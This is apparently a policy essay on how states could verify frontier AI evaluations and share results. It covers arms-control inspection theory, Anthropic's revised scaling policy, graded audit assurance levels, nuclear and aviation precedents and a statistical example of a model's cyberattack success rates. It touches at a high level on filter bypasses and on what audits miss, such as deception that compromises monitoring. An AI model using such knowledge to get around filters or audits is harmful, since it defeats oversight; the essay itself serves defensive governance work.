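Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that A detects an attempt, k is B's cost of making an attempt, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period. S is the total value they save by avoiding conflict. G is how much better off B would be with the new arms than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the largest reward B stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

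Suppose that λ is 0.2, k is 0.1, δ is 0.9, S is 1 and G is 4. A then has to detect at least 61% of attempts. If spying detects only 40%, the two sides need inspections. If inspections raise detection to 80%, A must give B at least 0.82 of the 1 unit they save to keep B honest, which leaves A with 0.18. But if the inspections also improve A's prospects in a war by more than 0.18, A would do better to attack than to keep the deal. B can foresee this, so it will refuse the inspectors.

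Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three cases that together account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which states could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, but the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where the trade-off seemed mild.

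The trade-off applies most directly when rival states test each other's AI models, because a tester could search the logs for unrepaired flaws or use a model's internals to build its own model. The White House made British testers wait, reportedly because of this kind of concern, even though Britain is an ally.

A smaller state acting as an inspector is unlikely to use what it learns to win an arms race, so the main danger is that someone steals the information from its computers. Better security can reduce that danger, whereas it would not have reassured Saddam Hussein about the inspectors themselves. Secure enclaves can also limit what an inspector learns.

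AI evaluations can also be inconclusive even when the evaluator has complete access to the model. Coe and Vaynman leave out this problem because they assume that a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. Anthropic could not determine whether its own models had crossed its biological threshold. An agreement based on such a threshold could fail even if nobody feared espionage.

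### What tests could verify in an international agreement

Most proposals for checking AI developers start at the national or company level. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. If countries do this through regulation, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers do not benefit from the weakest rules. In November 2026, its chief executive Amodei called for rules to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

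If several states adopted such rules by treaty, evaluations could check only some of them:

| Possible rule | What tests can show | What requires other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Released models must have effective filters | Whether known attacks get past the filters, in any language a tester chooses | Whether the developer protects the weights from theft |
| No release above a capability threshold without safeguards | That a submitted model is above the threshold; a low score is weaker evidence that it is below | Whether the submitted model is the one customers use |
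| No training above a threshold | What an existing checkpoint can do | Whether other training runs are under way |
| No secret internal models | Nothing, because testers cannot test a model they do not know about | Records of computing use, staff interviews and whistleblowers |
| Limits on using AI to build AI | Whether a model is capable of the work | Logs of the work it actually did |

Any state with an account can check the filters on released models without the developer's cooperation, much as states in the 1920s could check each other's warships. An agreement could start with these filters. But the most dangerous models may be ones that no customer can use, and the parties would need inspections to check those.

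Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Rival states would probably want something close to the highest level, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

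An agreement also has to preserve useful applications. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general problem in which states may want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. A model that finds security flaws can help attackers or defenders, so a capability test alone cannot show which use a state intends.

### When only the host state can compel a developer

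Suppose a ministry in a smaller state discovers that a foreign developer's filters no longer block requests for help with biological weapons. The ministry can tell the developer, warn other governments and stop buying the product. But it usually has to ask the developer's host state to order a repair or demand the company's records, unless it is in the EU, which has its own powers over developers that sell there.

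The host state may agree with the finding and still worry about slowing its own industry. Amodei, who wants stricter rules, also argues against pausing AI development because authoritarian states must not build AI first. A government that shared this view might accept a small fix but resist withdrawing a model.

The host state's powers could also weaken. In 2026, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress. thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill appeared to prevent US states from blocking dangerous deployments and to set a very high threshold for the federal government to block them. thezvi found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some respects and weaker in others. If the federal government had little power to block a model, a foreign ministry would gain little by persuading it that the model was dangerous.

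A smaller state has the best chance if the host state's experts can reproduce its finding. The ministry should keep everything those experts need to repeat the test, and share the hazardous details in confidence. It can also ask for a specific remedy, such as a repaired filter and a retest by a certain date, so that others can easily see a refusal or a missed deadline.

### When a developer changes its own promise

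A developer can also avoid a violation by changing the promise first. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened its case for joint action by the industry. Governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND study that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

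Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mention another argument for the change. A promise to pause gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, so it could have distorted the evidence it depended on. They also point out that the promise was weaker than many people believed, because from its second version the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

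Anthropic's new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Some of its promises depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. To check this promise, an outsider would need to know about unreleased models at several companies and what Anthropic believed about them. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies.

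The safety goals are easier to check but have no fixed consequence. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result, but an auditor with the data could repeat the comparison.

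Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the revision broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

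Anthropic's reasons are credible, and it made the change openly. But outsiders had no power to refuse it, so the earlier promise protected them less than its wording suggested. The policy has also kept changing. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since February, and the May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An auditor therefore has to compare a model with the version in force when Anthropic deployed it. The auditor should also check whether the promise appears in the separate framework Anthropic published to meet its legal obligations, since the company can drop a purely voluntary promise without breaking the law.

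Some later changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to commission a full external review only if a risk report covered a highly capable model and contained significant redactions, and the company's leaders judged whether both conditions applied. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

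A company can also slow development without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The public cannot observe when training starts or how the company uses a model internally. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to, and a statement from them in January would be much better evidence of the delays than the announcement.

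### Do evaluations make it easier to continue?

Some campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI consider evaluations harmful. They argue that a test reduces risk only if something stops a developer whose model fails it, and that work on evaluations draws money and talent away from campaigns for laws that would stop such developers. They also object that evaluators let development continue until someone demonstrates a danger. In their view, expert disagreement about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction is reason enough to make developers prove safety before they continue. The public may also mistake evaluators' silence for independent reassurance, even though evaluators depend on developers for access and often share staff and social circles with them.

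Defenders of evaluations reply that the EU and several US states now have laws on frontier AI, and that legislators can more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run. This answers part of the objection, but most of these laws require developers to assess or disclose risks, not to pass an outside test. Defenders also argue that evidence of danger would help campaigners persuade legislators to change the burden of proof. US law did not require drug makers to prove that their products worked until 1962, after a disaster abroad caused a public outcry. Defenders justify shared staff on the grounds that few people have the necessary skills and that financial regulators also hire from industry. That does not address the dependence on access, which is the more serious problem.

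The two sides disagree most about what should happen when evidence is missing or inconclusive. In the illustrative calculation, if developers may deploy unless an audit publicly finds a violation, 130 of the 200 violators deploy, including the 70 whose findings were never published. If developers need a published clean report first, those 70 have to wait. The 60 that the audit missed deploy under either rule, so shifting the burden of proof does not make up for weak tests.

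Evaluators cannot set that rule themselves, but they can make their work harder to misuse. Before a test begins, they can state publicly what result would lead them to advise against deployment. In the report, they can say whether the model reached that result and whether the test was strong enough for a negative result to be informative.

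## Choosing a disclosure arrangement

The disclosure arrangement determines who sees an evaluation's results. Only those people benefit when an evaluator states in advance what result would count against deployment. Most existing arrangements grew out of individual contracts and laws, but a group of states designing a new one could choose among five broad types or combine them.

### Five arrangements

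Full public reporting is the simplest arrangement. On a fixed date, the evaluator publishes the model version, the test conditions, every score and the transcripts. A ministry in a small country then has the same evidence as one in Washington, and nobody can take it back. Canada's innovation ministry comes close to proposing this arrangement with its principle of maximum transparency by default. The main objection is that the transcript of a successful attack also serves as instructions for repeating it. Supporters can reasonably reply that evaluators need to withhold only the dangerous details, but then someone has to decide which details are dangerous, and readers have to trust that decision.

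METR's usual practice is meant to make that trust easier. The developer publishes a redacted report, and an auditor who has read the full text states whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. Critics can object that readers still rely on an auditor who needs the developer's goodwill to be invited back. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that depend on hidden evidence, which helps when only a small part of the argument is hidden. It helps much less with METR's 80% estimate for Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the reasoning.

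Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance. An auditor publishes its conclusion with a standard level that shows how deeply it looked, so buyers and foreign ministries can compare audits without reading the evidence. Companies could look for lenient auditors, or advertise a shallow audit as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. They accept that a body with real powers may take time to build.

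Another option is to report results confidentially to several governments, as in Chatham House's plan for testing institutes to share threat information. Each government would receive the same report before a model's release. But every recipient is another target for spies, and a government could use details of unrepaired flaws in its own attacks. Supporters can reply that the report need only describe what the model did, while details of the flaws go first to the companies that can repair them. Even so, the arrangement does not help states outside the group, or members of the public who want to know whether officials acted on a warning.

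Finally, an international body could give all its members the same data. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its scientific panel on AI sends its assessments to all member states simultaneously to "level the information playing field". A more ambitious body would also distribute test data, but host states would probably refuse to show rivals evidence about unreleased models. The body could start with released models, but it would then miss models that developers use only internally.

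None of these arrangements gives smaller states early, checkable evidence without creating a security risk or a need to trust someone. A combination is more likely to work, because test counts can go to everyone even when transcripts cannot.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each including the access of the levels below it. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

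| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What a favourable conclusion supports | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, the chain of thought and log-probabilities, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | The auditor found no glaring problems in one system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
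| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, computing records, full safety arguments, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and follows its policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion, tampered hardware |
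| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors have already run early pilots, and even a short outside review is better evidence than a company's self-assessment. Under the standards of some other fields, such a review would not count as an audit, because the auditor accepts most of what the company says.

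For the most advanced developers, where an error could do more harm, the near-term goal is AAL-2. At this level, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues suggested defining the "most advanced" developers as those that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if the industry invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, so requiring either would have encouraged auditors to claim more confidence than they had.

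METR's 11-week review of Anthropic's work on automated research had some features of AAL-2, including internal data and staff interviews, but covered only one kind of risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A company may have a safe public chatbot and a riskier internal model, or protect its public interface well and its weights badly. It may also relax a filter the week after the audit. They therefore want a grade to fall automatically or expire when its assumptions stop being true.

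### Relying on a grade without seeing the evidence

A foreign ministry that receives only an assurance grade should not treat it as a safety rating. A high-assurance audit could find that a company's safeguards are very poor, while an AAL-1 audit might find no problems because the auditor did not look far enough. The ministry also needs the audit's conclusion, scope and date, and a list of any access the company refused.

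It then has to decide whether to trust the auditor. As one check, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. By their estimate for AAL-2, auditing six leading developers a second time would cost at least $6 million, which is small compared with the £120 million Britain recently added to AISI's funding. Overseers with less money could choose audits to repeat at random. If each audit had a 10% chance of being repeated, an auditor who inflated five grades would have a 41% chance of having at least one of them checked. If each had a 30% chance, the figure would be 83%.

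For a smaller state, the choice of overseers may matter even more than the number of checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight board. A state that helps choose the people who see the evidence has some reason to trust a grade based on it. If only the host state appoints them, other states have little more reason to trust the grade than to trust the host state's own claims.

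With shared oversight, an AAL-2 grade would be good evidence that a developer had not made serious mistakes in the areas examined. It would not be enough for a state that suspects the developer of elaborate deception. It would also leave open local questions outside the audit's scope, such as whether a model helps with mobile-payment fraud in Kiswahili.

### Nuclear and aviation precedents

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes closest to giving every state the same evidence. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, collects readings from a worldwide network of sensors. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that members must receive all raw data and analysis in a "reliable, equal and timely fashion". Within hours of a suspected nuclear test, every member learns its location, time, depth and magnitude. Later reports describe any radioactive traces that may indicate a nuclear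 explosion. Authorised users get the data through secure accounts, and each government judges the evidence for itself.

The treaty text published by the CTBTO also provides that a state party cannot be deprived of its membership. The sharing did not have to wait for the treaty to take effect, because the network and data centre operate provisionally until then, under a policy-making body of all signatory states (CTBTO, 2025).

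All CTBTO members have access to the same data, but some are less able to use it. The CTBTO encourages each member to set up a national data centre, and in 2022 it launched a programme of training and support that includes help with technical systems for the least developed countries (CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*). An AI body that distributed logs without similar help would mostly benefit states that already had testing institutes.

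The comparison with nuclear test monitoring fails for AI. Sensors in other countries can detect seismic waves from an underground nuclear explosion whether or not the state responsible cooperates, but an AI developer's internal test leaves records only on computers the developer controls. An international body would first have to get those records from the company or its host state. The log of a successful cyberattack could also help someone repeat it, whereas seismic readings don't help anyone build a bomb.

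The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, follows almost the opposite rule. Its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, forbids the agency to pass information from its inspections to any other state, organisation or person. It can give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's duties require. It can publish summary figures on nuclear material if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. If the board finds that a state has broken its obligations, the agency's statute requires the board to report this to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

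Applied to AI, this rule would protect trade secrets and still guarantee that every state heard about a confirmed violation. But IAEA inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, and the agency plans its checks around fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Testers have no comparable measure of a dangerous AI ability, because test results depend on how the ability is elicited and thresholds keep changing. If inspectors could seldom confirm a violation, most states might never receive any information.

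Aviation falls between the two nuclear systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each member state supervises aviation safety. Other members can read the full audit reports on a secure website, and the public can see scores for the main areas of supervision. When auditors find a significant safety concern, ICAO informs all members and can publish the concern if the state fails to resolve it. Every government, including those with no large aircraft industry, therefore learns more than the public.

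ICAO, however, audits governments, not aircraft manufacturers. An AI equivalent would assess whether the United States or China supervises its developers properly, and neither has agreed to such an audit. ICAO also has detailed international standards, which frontier AI lacks. And a country can refuse to let an unsafe airline land, but it cannot stop an attacker abroad from using a dangerous model against its hospitals.

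### What the international scientific panels can see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from one of two international groups that already pool evidence about AI. The report originated with the countries that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, but their task of synthesising current scientific evidence does not give them a right to inspect a developer's files.

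The UN General Assembly created the other group, a panel of 40 scientists and experts, in August 2025. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel publishes annual assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, and it can issue shorter briefs between them. It can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. It has no regulatory powers, and nothing in its published mandate lets it demand test records.

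The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the effect of such limits. Laws require some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Most states depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit, and many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, although a capability test for cyberattacks can be relevant to both civilian and military security.

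A developer or testing institute could voluntarily show the panel unpublished results. But the panel is useful to smaller states because it gives everyone the same assessment, so it would have to leave out any details it had promised to keep secret. Readers would then need to trust the panel much as they trust METR.

That trust depends partly on the panel's independence. Members must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel has not settled how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Publishing members' declarations of interest would partly address this objection.

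Agreement between the safety report and the United Nations panel should not count as fully independent confirmation, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The panel also cites the report for its statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

Annual assessments are also too slow for decisions about a particular model. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, shortly before the Hugging Face breach, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A ministry can use both groups to understand the state of the science, but it needs another source for early warning. The panel suggests that the UN could host continuous discussions between developers, governments and scientists.

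### Six successes in 40 attempts

Suppose an unreleased model completes a simulated cyberattack in 6 of 40 attempts without safeguards and in 1 of 40 with them. The developer plans to release the model 30 days after the test. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Recipient | What it receives | When | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | All 80 transcripts, both versions of the model, the filter records and permission to run more attempts | During the test | Why attempts succeeded or failed, and whether further runs give the same result |
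| Regulator | The full report, all transcripts and the evaluator's comments | Day 3 | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims and the release meets legal requirements |
| All states | Counts, model version, tools, budget, scoring rule, the general types of weakness exploited and defensive advice | Day 10 | That the model sometimes succeeds, how uncertain the rates are, and which of their systems to repair first |
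| Public | Counts, main test conditions and the evaluator's statement on redactions | Day 30, or day 90 if the developer does not release the model | How often the model succeeded, and whether the evaluator thinks the missing details matter |

The developer might announce that its safeguards reduced the success rate by 83%, from 15% to 2.5%. Anyone who has the number of successes and total runs, with and without safeguards, can see how uncertain this is. The exact 95% interval is about 6% to 30% without safeguards and 0.1% to 13% with them, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11. The safeguards may well work, but these runs are not strong evidence that they do. Publishing the counts would reveal this without helping an attacker.

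The embedded evaluator can also run another 40 attempts with each version to see whether the pattern continues. If the success rates stayed the same, the p-value for all the runs together would fall to about 0.01. The evaluator can also read the transcripts, which might show that filters stopped 30 of the 40 protected attempts and that the model succeeded in one of the other ten. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but this result would suggest that the protection comes almost entirely from the filters. An attacker who got past them might then succeed about as often as with an unprotected model.

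A regulator could use the same transcripts to question the developer before release. It might require better filters, or ask why the evaluator and the developer disagree about a particular run. Early access would be of little use to a regulator with neither the staff to read the transcripts nor the power to delay the release.

Other governments would have 20 days before the release to warn hospitals and repair likely weaknesses. Even at a 2.5% success rate, an attacker would need only 28 independent attempts for a 50% chance of success, if the developer did not close the account first. Without safeguards, five attempts would be enough.

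The version for all states could leak because it has so many recipients. It contains no transcripts or working exploits, so a leak would mainly reveal the developer's plans and the general areas that defenders need to repair. That would be harmful, but much less so than a leak of the regulator's file.

### Decisions for the designer

The designer should choose recipients according to what they need to do. A hospital regulator needs defensive advice and an idea of how likely an attack is, but not an exploit. States should also know that they will keep receiving reports during a diplomatic dispute. A rule like the test-ban treaty's protection of membership would help if it also protected access to the data.

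Public release is the easiest trigger for disclosure for outsiders to observe, but it never occurs for a model used only internally. California's incident rules did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Better triggers would be the first internal use of a model above a fixed size, the completion of an agreed test, and any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

Some delay in disclosure gives companies time to repair flaws and correct errors. The designer should set a deadline for each recipient and let someone other than the developer decide on extensions. The test conditions can often be released on time even if a dangerous detail must be withheld for longer.

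Security conditions should depend on the material. Test counts need little protection, while transcripts may have to stay in a supervised reading room or a secure enclave. If states had to meet the strictest standard before receiving anything, many smaller ones would get nothing, not even the advice they need to defend themselves. Richer members could pay for these states' secure equipment and training, as the CTBTO's support programme does for some of its members.

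Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disagreements over redactions. The arbitrator should see the full text and rule before the publication date. The developer should have to justify each redaction separately, as companies must in some EU proceedings. A passage containing hazardous details should stay hidden until the arbitrator has ruled, but one redacted as a commercial secret could be published if the developer misses the deadline for justifying the redaction.

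A pool like the proposed AI Assessment Fund could pay for audits, as long as developers do not choose which auditors receive the money. Host governments could contribute too, but sharing control of the pool matters as much as sharing control of an oversight board. The UN Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI might help poorer states build the capacity to use the evaluation results they receive, but it would not by itself pay for independent audits.

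Most smaller states cannot impose the large fines that might persuade a developer to hand over its records. Auditors can impose a simpler penalty, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, by drawing adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. The disclosure arrangement could also automatically lower the company's assurance level and notify every member that the company's report is late. A ministry could then treat the missing report as a failed requirement when deciding whether to buy the model.
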